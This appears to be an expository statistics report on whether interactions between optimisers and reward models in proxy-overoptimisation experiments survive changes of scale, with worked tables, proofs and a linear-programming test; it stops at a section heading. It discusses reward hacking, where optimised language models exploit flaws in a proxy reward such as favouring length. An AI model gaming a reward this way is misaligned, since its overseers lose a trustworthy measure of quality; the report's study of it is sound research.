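# Removable and essential interactions between optimisers and reward models in measurements of proxy failure

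## What is an interaction between an optimiser and a reward model?

An interaction, in statistics, is a departure from additivity. Two factors interact when the effect of changing both differs from the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. In research on how AI training goes wrong, one factor is often the optimiser, a procedure that steers a language model towards high-scoring outputs, and the other is the reward model, the learned scorer that supplies the scores. The outcome is some better measure of whether the outputs really improved. The smallest example has two of each:

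| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimiser 1** | 1 | 2 |
| **Optimiser 2** | 2 | 4 |

The entries are made-up averages of a quality score. Switching from optimiser 1 to optimiser 2 gains 1 point under reward model 1 and 2 points under reward model 2, so the advantage of optimiser 2 seems to depend on the reward model. If we take the base-2 logarithm of every entry, the rows become (0, 1) and (1, 2), and the switch gains 1 point under either reward model. The logarithm removes the interaction without changing the systems or the order of their scores.

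### Proxy reward and gold reward

People can usually say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Developers therefore train reward models on these preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers replace the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a component that outputs a single number. They then train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair labelled. In one example from the survey, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma"; the other, which the annotator preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the information may be out of date.

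Training fits the scores to the labels through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′ with rewards r(x, y) and r(x, y′),

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every score leaves each predicted preference unchanged. Comparisons can therefore identify reward differences but not absolute levels, as Liu and colleagues point out, so the zero point of a reward scale is a convention.

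The score that the optimiser increases is called the proxy reward because the reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons and will misjudge some outputs. Measuring the damage requires a better judge, and human judgement is expensive at the volume these experiments need. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained much smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. After optimising against a proxy, they could score the outputs with the gold model to measure how much the outputs had really improved by the gold model's standard.

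*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses this design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. "Gold" is a relative term in all such work, because the gold model has faults of its own. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their set-up leaves out is the gap between the labels and what people actually want.

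### Optimisers, KL distance and overoptimisation

The simplest optimiser is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and a larger n means harder optimisation. Researchers can reuse one pool of responses for every n. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), for example, samples 256 responses per prompt and sorts them from lowest to highest proxy reward. The response at rank i has the highest proxy reward in a random draw of n from this pool with probability C(i−1, n−1) / C(256, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each response's gold reward by that probability and adding the results gives the expected gold reward of best-of-n for any n up to 256.

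Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead. The model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more probable in small steps. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalised problem has an exact mathematical solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(β × proxy reward), where a larger β means a weaker penalty, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Aouad and colleagues use this "exponential tilting" as an idealised stand-in for reinforcement learning that leaves out the complications of real training runs.

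Both optimisers change the policy, which is the set of probabilities that the language model assigns to possible responses. The usual measure of this change is the KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence). It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the optimised policy to its probability under the initial one, averaged over responses that the optimised policy produces. The distance is zero when the two policies are the same. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues compute it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Later work, including *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, treats this formula as an upper bound. KL distance is an unreliable way to compare optimisers, because reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL distance than best-of-n does for a comparable amount of optimisation.

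Proxy and gold reward tend to rise together at the start of optimisation. With further optimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. This is overoptimisation, a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on examples in which longer answers were always better. The model would score long answers highly, and optimisation would lengthen answers well past the point where extra length helps.

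An imperfect proxy does not always produce this pattern. Wahi (2026) observes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that best-of-n can do no systematic harm if the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, because the proxy then ranks every output correctly. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors fall on outputs that the optimiser can reach and will favour. This is a good reason to expect an optimiser's effect to depend on the reward model, and therefore to vary both in experiments.

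### The factorial comparison

An experiment that runs every optimiser against every reward model is a factorial comparison. For example, Aouad and colleagues ran best-of-n and tilting against proxy reward models of three sizes. They were looking for a scaling law rather than an interaction, but the design is the same. The results fill a table with two rows, one for each optimiser, and three columns, one for each reward model. Each cell holds the average gold reward for that combination, called the cell mean. m₁₂ is the mean in row 1, column 2, and so on.

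The main effect of the optimiser is the difference between the row averages. In the opening table the rows average 1.5 and 3, so the main effect is 1.5, and the symmetry of the table makes the main effect of the reward model 1.5 as well. The cell means are additive if each one is the sum of a number belonging to its row and a number belonging to its column. Additivity would have put a 3 in the bottom right cell: 1 to start with, plus 1 for the better optimiser and 1 for the better reward model. The interaction contrast measures the discrepancy:

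m₁₁ − m₁₂ − m₂₁ + m₂₂ = (m₂₂ − m₁₂) − (m₂₁ − m₁₁).

The right-hand side is the effect of switching optimiser under reward model 2 minus the effect of the same switch under reward model 1. The same four terms can be regrouped as the difference between the effects of switching reward model under each optimiser, so the contrast is symmetric in the two factors. For a two-by-two table, it is zero exactly when the means are additive. The opening table gives 1 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 1 on the raw scale and 0 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 0 after taking base-2 logarithms.

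Wahi supplies a case small enough to work out exactly. There are only five possible outputs, with known starting probabilities and known true rewards, so the true reward can serve as gold. Proxy A overrates two rare, poor outputs. Proxy B puts its largest error on the commonest output, which is worthless. The starting policy earns 0.3085. With each optimiser at the top of the range that Wahi explores (β = 20 for tilting, n = 4,096 for best-of-n), the formulas give these true rewards:

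| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| **Exponential tilting** | 0.398 | 0.095 |
| **Best-of-n** | 0.100 | 0.000 |

Whether the choice of optimiser matters more under proxy A or proxy B depends on how the loss is measured. Best-of-n yields 0.298 less reward than tilting under proxy A and 0.095 less under proxy B, so the absolute loss is about three times as large under proxy A, and the interaction contrast is about 0.20. The proportional loss is larger under proxy B, where best-of-n loses nearly all of tilting's reward, compared with three quarters under proxy A.

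The table also omits how true reward changed during optimisation. Under proxy A, best-of-n peaked at a true reward of about 0.680 before falling to 0.100, and tilting peaked at about 0.666 before falling to 0.398. Had both stopped at their peaks, best-of-n would have done slightly better. A cell mean depends on the amount of optimisation as well as the optimiser and the reward model, so a table that doesn't state that amount is incomplete.

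### Why the measuring scale matters

Researchers often describe the causes of proxy failure as interacting. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace reward hacking, the broader name for exploiting faults in a proxy, to the interaction of three forces, including the information lost when human values are reduced to a single score and the search pressure of a powerful optimiser. *Countdown-Code* (2026) attributes it to "the interaction of imperfect reward signals and sufficient optimization pressure". Both papers use "interaction" to mean a mechanism, whereas an interaction contrast measures only a kind of non-additivity. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, regret the terminology because statistical interaction need not imply that the factors act on each other in any physical or biological way.

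Their example from epidemiology shows that the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale. In the study they discuss, the risk of lung cancer, relative to people who neither smoked nor had worked with asbestos, was 21.7 for smoking alone, 10.2 for asbestos exposure alone and 43.1 for both. If the two excess risks added, the last figure would be 30.9; if the risks multiplied, it would be 221.3. The interaction contrast is therefore positive for the risks themselves and negative for their logarithms, though only the shortfall from 221.3 was statistically significant. Whether asbestos makes smoking more or less dangerous depends on what "more dangerous" means. Berrington de González and Cox add that we rarely have the biological knowledge to settle the choice of scale.

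Gold reward has rival scales too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the exponential of a reward difference is the odds that one response beats another. Suppose evaluators compare the outputs in each cell of a two-by-two table with the same baseline response. To keep questions of averaging out of the way, suppose also that all the outputs within a cell are equally good. Let the odds of beating the baseline be 1, 2, 2 and 4, as in the opening table. The same results then look like this on three scales in ordinary use:

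| Scale | m₁₁ | m₁₂ | m₂₁ | m₂₂ | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of beating the baseline | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | +1 |
| Reward (logarithm of the odds) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Win rate | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 80% | −3.3 points |

Three teams could each do the arithmetic correctly and reach different conclusions. A team that reports odds would conclude that the better optimiser helps more under reward model 2, one that reports win rates would conclude that it helps less, and one that reports reward would find no difference.

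More data would not settle the question either. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 observations in which the logarithm of the outcome is the sum of two factors and some noise. A regression on the logarithm shows no sign of an interaction (p = 0.57), while a regression on the raw outcome shows a significant one. The significant result is correct for the raw scale, on which the effects do not add. A larger sample would make that clearer, but it would not show whether the raw scale was the right one to use.

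Psychologists met the same difficulty decades ago. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) argued that the probability of a correct response matters only as a reflection of something underlying it, such as the state of a memory, so the interpretation of an interaction depends on how that probability maps to the underlying quantity. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) surveyed the field in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* and found that experimental psychologists were generally unaware of this point. Experiments on proxy failure have the same structure, because researchers care about how good the outputs are but record a number from a neural network trained on comparisons.

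Some interactions do not depend on the scale in this way. An increasing rescaling is any strictly increasing transformation of the outcome, so it keeps the order of the values but may change the distances between them. Statisticians call an interaction removable if some increasing rescaling of the cell means makes them additive, and essential if none does. When the effect of the optimiser in an experiment depends on the reward model, the interaction is removable if some increasing rescaling of the mean gold rewards would make that effect the same under every reward model.

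## Which interactions in a two-by-two table disappear when the scale changes?

An increasing rescaling can make a two-by-two table additive exactly when each factor's effect has the same sign (positive, negative or zero) at both levels of the other factor. With two optimisers and two reward models, the same optimiser must do better under both reward models, or the optimisers must tie under both. Likewise, the same reward model must do better with both optimisers, or the reward models must tie with both. If either condition fails, the interaction is essential.

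### Proof of the rule

Suppose that some increasing function g makes the table additive. The interaction contrast of the rescaled means is then zero, so

g(m₁₁) − g(m₂₁) = g(m₁₂) − g(m₂₂).

The left side is optimiser 1's advantage under reward model 1, and the right side is its advantage under reward model 2, both on the new scale. A strictly increasing function never changes the sign of a difference, so the two advantages had the same sign on the old scale too. Regrouping the terms gives the same result for the reward models. The function must be strictly increasing because, as Rohrer and Arslan point out in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a constant function would remove every interaction and every main effect by giving all observations the same value.

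For the converse, suppose that the signs agree. If one factor has no effect at either level of the other, the table is already additive. Otherwise one optimiser is better throughout, and so is one reward model. Number them so that the better ones come first, which makes m₁₁ the highest mean and m₂₂ the lowest. Then build g as follows:

1. Set g(m₂₂) = 0.
2. Set g(m₁₂) = a and g(m₂₁) = b, where a and b are any positive numbers in the same order as m₁₂ and m₂₁ (and equal if those two means are equal).
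3. Set g(m₁₁) = a + b.

Since a + b is larger than both a and b, the new values keep the order of the old ones, and joining the points with straight lines gives an increasing function. The contrast on the new scale is (a + b) − a − b + 0 = 0, which completes the proof. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) includes a similar construction by Geoffrey Iverson, who co-wrote the survey by Wagenmakers and colleagues.

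The last step could instead set g(m₁₁) = a + b + c, which keeps the order as long as c > −min(a, b). The contrast is then c. Rescaling can therefore reverse any removable interaction as well as remove it. It can also create an interaction of either sign in an additive table where both factors have an effect.

*The Problem with Interactions* (Grossmann, 2025) gives a two-by-two table of success rates, with 60% and 30% in the top row, 80% at the bottom left and the fourth cell blank. The puzzle is to find the number for the fourth cell that would mean there is no interaction. The answer is 50% if the effects add and 40% if they multiply. By the rule above, every number strictly between 30% and 80% is the right answer on some increasing scale.

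An interaction that changes sign between two increasing scales must be removable. Rohrer and Arslan simulated a company that trials a mentoring programme on remote and on-site staff. Mentoring lowers the share who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. The reduction is much larger for on-site staff in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote staff in logits, the logarithm of the odds of quitting (1.46 against 0.59).

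This is because, when the two contrasts have opposite signs, some sum of the two scales with positive weights has a contrast of zero, and a positively weighted sum of increasing functions is itself increasing. In the mentoring example, the logit plus about 8.3 times the probability gives a contrast of zero. That scale is impractical for reporting results, but an interaction is removable if any such increasing scale exists.

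Removable interactions can still matter a great deal. If the company wants to prevent as many resignations as possible, it should mentor the on-site staff, regardless of the logits. Berrington de González and Cox warn that researchers who counted only reversals as interactions would miss interesting and important ones. They also think it is a mistake to achieve additivity by using a scale that is hard to interpret. Taking the cube root of the outcome might remove an interaction, but it is unlikely to be a good basis for interpretation unless the outcome represents a volume.

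### Three tables on raw and logarithmic scales

The next table gives three made-up experiments comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning (RL). The contrast is RL's advantage under reward model 2 minus its advantage under reward model 1. All logarithms are natural.

| What reverses | Best-of-n, model 1 | Best-of-n, model 2 | RL, model 1 | RL, model 2 | Contrast, raw | Contrast, logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
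| The better optimiser | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | +0.8 | +0.76 |
| The better reward model | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.6 | −0.44 |
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −0.29 |

In the table where the better optimiser reverses, RL loses by 0.4 under reward model 1 and wins by 0.4 under reward model 2. An increasing rescaling can change the sizes of these differences but not their signs. The contrast is the win minus the loss, a positive number minus a negative one, so it is positive on every increasing scale. Its size still depends on the scale, so we should name the scale when we call one crossover "larger" than another.

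The interaction is essential in the case where the better reward model changes with the optimiser. Reward model 2 is better with best-of-n (1.4 against 1.0) but worse with RL (1.8 against 2.0). Someone who compared only the optimisers would think the interaction was removable, because RL wins by 1.0 under reward model 1 and by 0.4 under reward model 2.

A line graph can hide a crossing, depending on which factor is on the horizontal axis. The RL line stays above the best-of-n line when the reward models are on that axis, but the lines for the two reward models cross when the optimisers are on it. Papers usually print only one of the two graphs, so to classify an interaction from a published graph, we have to redraw it with the factors swapped or compare the numbers in both directions.

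In the table where nothing reverses, the raw effects add exactly, but taking logarithms produces an interaction. RL's score is twice the other optimiser's under reward model 1 (2 against 1) but only 1.5 times as high under reward model 2 (3 against 2), so its proportional advantage is smaller under reward model 2. Squaring the scores instead gives an interaction contrast of +2. A report that an optimiser and a reward model do *not* interact therefore depends on the scale as much as a report that they do.

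There is an exception when one factor has no effect. If the choice of reward model makes no difference with either optimiser, the two columns are identical on any scale. Tsandilas and Casiez, in *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*, prove a general version of this for monotone transformations. Loftus evidently intended the same exception in 1978, but his printed sentence has "uninterpretable" where it should have "interpretable". Garcia-Marques and colleagues quote the sentence with the correction.

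In a table without ties, the interaction is removable if the best and worst of the four cells are diagonally opposite, and essential otherwise. Four different means can be ordered in 24 ways. Iverson sorts these into 8 in which the interaction is removable, 8 in which one factor's effect reverses and 8 in which both factors' effects reverse. In Wahi's example with five possible outputs, tilting with proxy A earned the most true reward and best-of-n with proxy B the least. Those cells are diagonally opposite, so the interaction is removable.

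### Loftus's four models and the terms in use

Loftus argued this from one hypothetical result. People try to remember something for 5 or 20 seconds, under one of two conditions. The probability of a correct response is higher in condition 1 at both delays. It falls with time in both conditions, but falls further in condition 2. Researchers would typically conclude that forgetting is faster in condition 2.

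Loftus then supposed that the probability reflects the "quality" of the information in memory, and drew four curves that might connect the two. A straight line (his model A) preserves the interaction. The other three curves all flatten out, so that each further improvement in quality adds less to the probability. Even so, they lead to three different conclusions:

- Under model B, quality still declines faster in condition 2.
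- Under model C, it declines equally fast in both conditions.
- Under model D, it declines more slowly in condition 2.

In all four models, quality is higher in condition 1 and declines over time. The models differ only in which condition declines faster. For this pattern of results, knowing that the curve flattens out is therefore not enough to determine which condition declines faster, although it is enough for some other patterns.

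Different fields have their own names for the distinction. Wagenmakers and colleagues list quantitative, ordinal, transformable, model-dependent and uninterpretable as synonyms for "removable". They list qualitative, crossover, disordinal, nontransformable, order-based, model-independent and interpretable as synonyms for "nonremovable". The word "essential" comes from a remark by Berrington de González and Cox that qualitative interaction could be called the only essential kind.

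Some of these names can be misleading. "Ordinal interaction" means a removable one, but Loftus uses "ordinal nonindependence" for a crossover. "Uninterpretable" is too strong when the measured outcome itself matters. Wagenmakers and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that it is useful to know that older people forget more of what they learned than younger people do. They object to extending such a finding from the number of items recalled to the underlying process of forgetting.

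### Ties and borderline interactions

If RL in the first of the three experiments had scored 1.0 instead of 0.6 under reward model 1, the optimisers would tie there, and RL would still win by 0.4 under reward model 2. Zero and positive count as different signs, so this interaction is essential. Loftus grouped such cases with the crossovers because the lines on one of the graphs touch.

Wagenmakers and colleagues classify interactions with an exact tie separately, as "borderline nonremovable", because any difference would change the classification. If RL's true mean under reward model 1 were 1.001, RL would win under both reward models and the interaction would be removable. If it were 0.999, there would be a crossover. An experiment would have to establish that the difference is exactly zero. A non-significant test does not establish this, since the experiment may have been too small to detect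 a difference. Bayesian methods can measure the evidence for a zero difference, but Wagenmakers and colleagues note that even Bayesians are sometimes reluctant to give an exact equality any probability.

Ties are especially suspicious near the top or bottom of a scale, because small differences are very hard to detect when performance is at chance or at its ceiling. Researchers could therefore manufacture a borderline interaction by including a condition that is far too hard or far too easy, such as a reward model so poor that neither optimiser gains anything from it. Garcia-Marques and colleagues would accept a tie only if the experiment had enough statistical power to find a difference and the null result held up in two or more experiments. This standard is sensible, but meeting it can only show that the difference is small.

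In practice, it may be reasonable to treat a very small difference as zero. If RL's mean is 1.001, the interaction disappears only on a scale where the step from 1.000 to 1.001 is as large as the step from 1.4 to 1.8. Such a scale exists, but it would be hard to defend as a measure of how good the outputs are. The interaction is still removable by definition, because the rule allows any increasing scale that gives additivity, even an absurd one.

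Borderline cases are very common. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 88 articles that *Psychology and Aging* published in 2008. They classified only 4 as nonremovable, and their charts show another 20 as removable and 42 as borderline. They had to classify nearly half of the 66 by eye, because the articles did not report all the necessary tests. The borderline count is also uncertain because a tie in this literature often amounts to one significant difference and one non-significant one. Many of the 42 could be removable interactions or crossovers in studies too small to distinguish them.

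Sixteen of the 24 possible orders are essential, so if all orders were equally likely we would expect far more than 4 clear cases in 66. But in real experiments, each factor's effect usually has the same direction at both levels of the other factor. Berrington de González and Cox agree that reversals are relatively rare, and usually of considerable interest when they occur. They give an example from a study of a million British women. Among women of normal weight, those who had used one type of hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who never had. Among obese women, the ratio was 0.67. No increasing scale for risk could make the therapy's effect the same in both groups.

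Wagenmakers and colleagues also tested whether researchers recognise the distinction by giving a questionnaire to 100 people, mostly master's students, doctoral students and professors, some from the University of Amsterdam's psychology department and some from a seminar on formal modelling. Each respondent saw graphs of three invented experiments, one for each kind of interaction. Each graph came with a claim about the underlying psychological process, such as that a longer delay affects the long-term memory of young adults more than that of older adults. Only 4 of the 100 correctly identified the removable interaction when they explained their answers. The team also checked 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks, and none mentioned that an interaction can disappear on another scale. Dunn and Anderson (2024) blamed the slow uptake of these ideas on the lack of a statistical test for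 removability, and proposed one in *The monotonic linear model*.

### Why the smallest effect depends on the scale

A two-by-two table has three effects: a main effect for each factor and the interaction. Garcia-Marques and colleagues argue that a change of scale can always remove the smallest of the three. To be comparable in size with the main effects, the interaction must be measured as half the interaction contrast, because each main effect is a difference between averages of two cells.

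A short derivation shows why they are right. Call the four means v₁ > v₂ > v₃ > v₄, from highest to lowest. Each of the three effects compares one pair of cells with the other pair, and there are only three ways to divide four cells into pairs:

- (v₁ + v₂) − (v₃ + v₄), which is positive on every increasing scale.
- (v₁ + v₃) − (v₂ + v₄), which is also positive on every increasing scale, because v₁ exceeds v₂ and v₃ exceeds v₄.
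- (v₁ + v₄) − (v₂ + v₃), which equals (v₁ − v₂) − (v₃ − v₄). This can have either sign, depending on how far the scale stretches the top gap compared with the bottom one.

The comparison of the best and worst cells with the middle two is always the smallest in magnitude, and it is the only one whose sign depends on the scale. It is the interaction if the best and worst cells are diagonally opposite, the main effect of the optimiser if they share a row, and the main effect of the reward model if they share a column.

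This corrects Loftus, who assumed that main effects are always safe to interpret. Comparing two cells directly is safe because an increasing rescaling keeps their order, but it can change the order of averages over two cells. In the experiment where the better optimiser reverses, RL has both the best score (1.8) and the worst (0.6). On the raw scale, RL and best-of-n tie with an average of 1.2. After taking logarithms, best-of-n has the higher average, and after squaring the scores, RL does. So when an essential interaction is present, which optimiser is better overall may depend on the scale.

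The result also means that removability is a property of the whole table. Garcia-Marques and colleagues imagine a study in which depressed and non-depressed people search a grid of letters for happy or sad words. The researchers predict that depressed people will find fewer happy words. Here are three of the possible results, as average numbers of words found:

| Depressed, happy words | Depressed, sad words | Non-depressed, happy words | Non-depressed, sad words | Contrast | Type of interaction |
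|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 11 | 13 | −4 | Removable |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −4 | Borderline |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 | −4 | Crossover |

The contrast is −4 every time. The type of interaction changes because the main effects change, for example when the sad words happen to be easier or harder to find. Garcia-Marques and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep at least one main effect small, and even suggest choosing slightly harder sad words to obtain a crossover.

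The same thing can happen in experiments on proxy failure, whether or not the experimenter intends it. In the table that opened this report, optimiser 1 scored 1 and 2 under the two reward models, and optimiser 2 scored 2 and 4. Suppose optimiser 2 had received less training, which lowered its scores by 1.5 points under both reward models. It would then score 0.5 and 2.5, and the removable interaction would become a crossover with the same contrast of 1. The experimenter chooses how much optimisation to apply, so a crossover between two optimisers may hold for some amounts and not for others.

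The amount of optimisation can also serve as a control. Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend a procedure called matching, in which memory researchers give each participant enough study time to reach the same level of recall, then compare how fast different groups forget. The equivalent here would be to choose n so that best-of-n ties with RL under one reward model, then compare the two under another. Any clear difference under the second reward model would be hard to attribute to the scale, because the optimisers tied under the first.

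Even a perfect measure of quality can show an interaction between factors whose underlying effects simply add. Garcia-Marques and colleagues describe an imaginary study of runners who sign up for a 5-kilometre race either a week or three months ahead, and who run either alone or with a friend. Early registration adds two training runs a week and a friend adds one, so the four groups train 2, 3, 4 and 5 times a week. Their race times are 30, 25, 23 and 22 minutes. A friend saves late registrants 5 minutes but early registrants only 1. The effects on training add and a stopwatch measures time accurately, so the interaction comes from the diminishing returns to training.

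In this example more training always means a faster race, so the interaction is removable. Gold reward, by contrast, can rise and then fall as optimisation continues. Suppose the optimiser and the reward model each add to the effective amount of optimisation, giving amounts of 1 and 2 in the top row and 2 and 3 in the bottom row. If gold reward is 1, 2 and 1 at those three amounts, the table of gold rewards has 1 and 2 in the top row and 2 and 1 in the bottom row. The effect of each factor now changes sign with the level of the other. No increasing rescaling of gold reward can remove this crossover, so the interaction is essential, even though it arises from two factors that add to the amount of optimisation and a peak in gold reward.

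## What changes when more optimisers and reward models are compared?

In a two-by-two table where neither factor's effect changes sign, some increasing scale always removes the interaction. This rule fails in larger tables. Here are made-up mean gold rewards for three optimisers and three reward models:

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimiser 1** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
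| **Optimiser 2** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Optimiser 3** | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Optimiser 3 is the best and optimiser 1 the worst under every reward model, and reward model 3 is the best and reward model 1 the worst with every optimiser. The table has no crossovers, but no increasing rescaling of its values makes it additive.

### Double cancellation

Suppose that some increasing rescaling did make the table additive. Each rescaled mean would then be the sum of a row score and a column score, aᵢ + bⱼ. An increasing rescaling keeps the order of the means, so two comparisons in the table give:

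- 3 is above 2, so a₁ + b₂ > a₂ + b₁.
- 8 is above 7, so a₂ + b₃ > a₃ + b₂.

When we add these inequalities, a₂ and b₂ cancel, which leaves a₁ + b₃ > a₃ + b₁. This would require the cell containing 4 to be above the cell containing 5, but it is below it.

On an additive scale, each change of optimiser is worth a fixed amount, and so is each change of reward model. Because 3 is above 2, moving from reward model 1 to 2 must be worth more than moving from optimiser 1 to 2. Because 8 is above 7, moving from reward model 2 to 3 must be worth more than moving from optimiser 2 to 3. Moving from reward model 1 to 3 must therefore be worth more than moving from optimiser 1 to 3. But 4 is below 5, so it must also be worth less.

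Measurement theorists call the violated condition double cancellation. It requires that, for any three optimisers and any three reward models, numbered in any order, if m₁₂ ≥ m₂₁ and m₂₃ ≥ m₃₂, then m₁₃ ≥ m₃₁. Because the table violates this condition, its interaction is essential, although nothing reverses. Berrington de González and Cox's remark that reversals are the only essential interactions holds for two-by-two tables, apart from ties, but not in general.

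The table contains nine two-by-two subtables, and in each the interaction is either absent or removable. But no single scale leaves all nine without an interaction, so checking them separately would miss the problem.

Mathematicians have counted how often this happens. Araujo, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Realizable Standard Young Tableaux*, study arrays of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on that increase along every row and down every column. They ask which of these arrays have the same order as some additive table. Their paper includes a formula for the total number of arrays, and an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, OEIS's *A211400*, lists how many are additive on some scale:

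| Size of table | Orders with no crossover | Additive on some scale | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 42 | 36 | 86% |
| 3 × 4 | 462 | 295 | 64% |
| 3 × 5 | 6,006 | 2,583 | 43% |
| 4 × 4 | 24,024 | 6,660 | 28% |

All six failures in three-by-three tables violate double cancellation. Araujo and colleagues prove that the additive share tends to zero as the longer side of the table grows, provided the shorter side is at least three. These shares weight every order equally, and additive orders may be more common in real experiments. Still, in a table with four optimisers and four reward models, the absence of a crossover is poor evidence that the interaction is removable.

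### Additive conjoint measurement

Double cancellation comes from additive conjoint measurement, a theory published in 1964 by the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey. *The Conjoint Measurement Problem* (Johnston, 1966) explains it with the loudness of pure tones, which depends on their intensity and frequency. Listeners cannot report loudness in units, but they can say which of two tones is louder. The question is whether we can give each intensity and each frequency a score so that adding a tone's two scores ranks all the tones in the order listeners gave. Whether an interaction is removable is the same question about gold reward, with optimisers and reward models in place of intensities and frequencies.

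Luce and Tukey proved that such scores exist if the data satisfy four axioms:

- The order is complete and has no cycles.
- Any change in one factor can be matched exactly by a change in the other.
- Double cancellation holds.
- No difference is infinitely large compared with another.

Under these axioms, the scores are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. We could then use order alone to determine how large the differences are.

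The matching axiom is the obstacle for experiments. It requires that if a better reward model improves optimiser 1's score, another optimiser gets exactly that improved score with the worse reward model. Applying the axiom repeatedly requires more and more optimisers, and Johnston calls the resulting system "quite unmanageable empirically". Many sets of scores usually reproduce the order in a finite table, so the table doesn't determine the sizes of the differences.

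Without the matching axiom, double cancellation is necessary for additivity but not always sufficient, because larger tables can also fail through longer cancellations. Araujo and colleagues describe a general pattern involving two groups of cells with no cell in common, where each row and each column contributes as many cells to one group as to the other. On an additive scale, the two groups must have equal totals, so the table cannot be additive if their cells can be paired so that every cell in one group is higher than its partner in the other. In the three-by-three example, the groups are 3, 5 and 8 against 2, 4 and 7.

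Araujo and colleagues conjecture that if a table has no ties and cannot be made additive, it contains this pattern, but nobody has proved it. We can still test whether a table can be made additive without looking for patterns.

### A test for tables of any size

Tversky (1967), in *A General Theory of Polynomial Conjoint Measurement*, points out that testing a measurement model is equivalent to asking whether a system of equations and inequalities has a solution. For an additive model the system is linear, which makes it easy for a computer to solve:

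1. Give each optimiser an unknown score aᵢ and each reward model an unknown score bⱼ. Set a₁ and b₁ to zero. This loses nothing, since adding a constant to all the row scores or all the column scores shifts every sum equally.
2. Sort the cell means from lowest to highest.
3. For each neighbouring pair in the sorted list, require the higher cell's sum to exceed the lower cell's sum by at least 1. If the two means tie, require equal sums. The number 1 is arbitrary, because we can multiply all the scores by any positive constant.
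4. Ask a linear-programming solver for scores that meet all the requirements.
5. If the solver finds them, the interaction is removable (or there was none on the original scale). To get the new scale, map each cell mean to its sum and join the points with straight lines. If no scores meet the requirements, the interaction is essential.

The three-by-three example gives eight requirements on four unknown scores. Three of them are that cell 3 exceeds cell 2, cell 5 exceeds cell 4 and cell 8 exceeds cell 7, each by at least 1. When we add these three together, every row score and every column score appears once on each side and cancels. This leaves 0 ≥ 3, which is false, so no scores can meet all eight requirements.

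Farkas' lemma guarantees that every unsolvable system has a weighted combination of requirements that ends in a contradiction like this. Many solvers can report the weights, which identify the comparisons responsible for the result. We can then check whether the experiment measured those cells precisely enough.

If we swap the 4 and the 5 in the example, the solver succeeds. Row scores of 0, 4 and 6 with column scores of 0, 5 and 8 give these sums:

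| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimiser 1** | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| **Optimiser 2** | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| **Optimiser 3** | 6 | 11 | 14 |

The sums have the same order as the entries in the swapped table, so that table's interaction is removable. The swap left the order within every row and column unchanged and reversed only the comparison between optimiser 1 with reward model 3 and optimiser 3 with reward model 1. A paper that compares optimisers only under the same reward model, and reward models only with the same optimiser, may leave out the comparison that determines whether the interaction is removable.

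Ties make the test stricter. Suppose the rows are (1, 2, 4), (2, 5, 6) and (3, 6, 7). The two 2s tie and so do the two 6s, which together force the cells containing 4 and 3 to be equal. They differ, so the interaction is essential. But raising the 2 in the top row to 2.001 makes the interaction removable. The same difficulty arises with borderline interactions in two-by-two tables.

### Two optimisers and any number of reward models

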